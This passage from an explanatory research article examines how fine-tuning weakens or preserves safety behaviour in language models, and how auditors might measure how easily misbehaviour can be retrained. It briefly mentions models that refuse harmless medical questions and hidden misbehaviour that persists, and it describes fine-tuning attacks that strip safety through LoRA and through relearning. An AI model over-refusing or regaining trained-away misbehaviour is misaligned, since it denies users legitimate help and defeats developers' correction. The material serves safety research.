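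### Separate fast and slow stores

Developers could also build in the two speeds, so that quick adaptation happens in one place and lasting behaviour stays in another. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) use prompts as the fast store and the model's weights as the slow one, and alternate between updating each. Another language model reads the results of attempted tasks and rewrites a small set of prompts, then reinforcement learning updates the weights for six steps while the model uses those prompts. Both stores learn from success on the same tasks, much as the two motor states learn from a shared error, so the more the prompts improve performance, the less is left for the weights to learn.

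Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in most of their experiments. Their method needed up to three times fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone, and at the same performance the model's outputs had drifted up to 70% less from the original, measured by KL divergence. Models trained this way also learned new tasks better afterwards. After ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model learned almost nothing from 400 steps of training on a hard fact-checking task, while a model trained with both stores learned it about as well as one with no earlier training.

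How much the prompts can absorb depends on the task. On the fact-checking task, the trained weights alone reached 11.6%, the new prompts alone 10.6%, and both together 21.2%. In mathematics, nearly all of the improvement came from the weights, so a demanding task could still change them a lot. The team measured drift on prompts from the trained tasks, so the 70% figure does not directly measure changes in refusals.

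Small add-on weights, such as those LoRA trains, can also serve as a fast store, but storing changes separately doesn't guarantee that the model stays safe. LoRA leaves the main weights unchanged, yet it made some of Guo and colleagues' models much less safe, just as the fast state in the motor model can completely hide the slow one. Separate storage makes the damage reversible, because removing the add-on weights restores the original model exactly, unless someone has merged them into the main weights.

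Safety behaviour shouldn't go into the fast store, at least if later tasks will use it too. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026), a model adapted its fast weights to six kinds of text in turn while its slow weights stayed frozen. It adapted quickly to each, but often lost the gains when it moved on to later ones.

Another line of research gives each connection several learning speeds. In 2016 Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a model of a synapse whose visible strength is linked to a chain of hidden variables, each slower to change than the last. Changes flow back and forth along the chain, like water between connected tanks of increasing size. Christos Kaplanis, Murray Shanahan and Claudia Clopath put such synapses into reinforcement learning agents in 2018 and found that the agents forgot less when tasks changed.

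A version with one visible weight $u$ and one hidden variable $h$ shows what this could do for safety behaviour:

$$u(n+1) = u(n) + B\,e(n) + a\,[h(n)-u(n)],$$

$$h(n+1) = h(n) + b\,[u(n)-h(n)].$$

Let $B = 0.3$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.01$. After long training towards +1, both variables are at 1. Two steps of reversal training towards −1 lower the visible weight to 0.04 but leave the hidden variable at 0.99. If the error is then zero, the visible weight rises to 0.64 within ten steps and settles at 0.91. The behaviour would therefore recover spontaneously and wouldn't fade again, because the two variables pull each other together and nothing pulls them towards zero. Longer reversal training would lower the hidden variable too, so it protects the behaviour only against short disturbances.

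### Auditing how easily behaviour changes

Huang and colleagues advise against auditing alignment by behaviour alone. An auditor could copy a model and count the steps that a fixed training recipe needs to bring the copy's average safety margin to zero. The auditor could also count the steps needed to restore misbehaviour that the developer has trained away. The recipe has to specify the learning rate and which weights may change, because safety losses differ so much between full fine-tuning and LoRA.

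These numbers mean little without a comparison. Some models learn everything faster, so the auditor should also count the steps each model needs to learn something unrelated to safety. For relearning, the best control is a model that behaves the same but never learned the misbehaviour, and the auditor would probably have to get one from the developer.

An auditor who has the suspected training data and an earlier checkpoint can run a quicker test. Huang and colleagues measured the log-probability of the bad advice before the first exposure and again after they had trained the misalignment away. It was 0.10 to 0.39 per token higher afterwards for all 12 repaired checkpoints. This difference can reveal earlier exposure, but it didn't grow steadily with the length of that exposure, so it can't replace measuring how much training the model needs to relearn the misalignment.

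Another test changes the weights at random instead of training them. Bach and colleagues moved the weights in 100 random directions and averaged how far the attack success rate stayed below 100%, a score called VISAGE. After fine-tuning on medium-gradient Dolly examples, their Llama model's attack success rate had risen only from 3.2% to 4.9%, but its VISAGE score had fallen from 67.7 to 59.3. The model had become easier to disrupt than the small rise in attack success rate indicated. They cite earlier work in which models with higher scores took more harmful data to break. However, fine-tuning pushes weights in consistent directions, so random changes may miss a weakness that training would expose.

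### When the lasting behaviour is harmful

Methods that preserve safety behaviour can also preserve faults. Self-generated replay and frozen weights keep whatever the model does when fine-tuning begins, including a tendency to refuse harmless medical questions or rare misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. With the coupled variables above, a short repair would fade just as a short attack would. Developers therefore need a way to switch the protection off and control over who can use it.

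It is also uncertain whether any of these methods works in the largest models. The diversity and sample-selection experiments used supervised training on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. RefusalGuard was tested on models with up to 14 billion, and most of the replay experiments used models with no more than 46 million. Tiwari and colleagues used reinforcement learning and included a model with 32 billion parameters, but they tested task performance rather than safety. Only part of Huang and colleagues' theory applies to reinforcement learning, because its split into a driving force and a rebound force assumes supervised training.

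The motor model unlearns most easily after short training. If language models have something like a slow state, a fault would likewise be easiest to remove soon after the language model learned it, which is a reason to test for misbehaviour during training as well as at the end.
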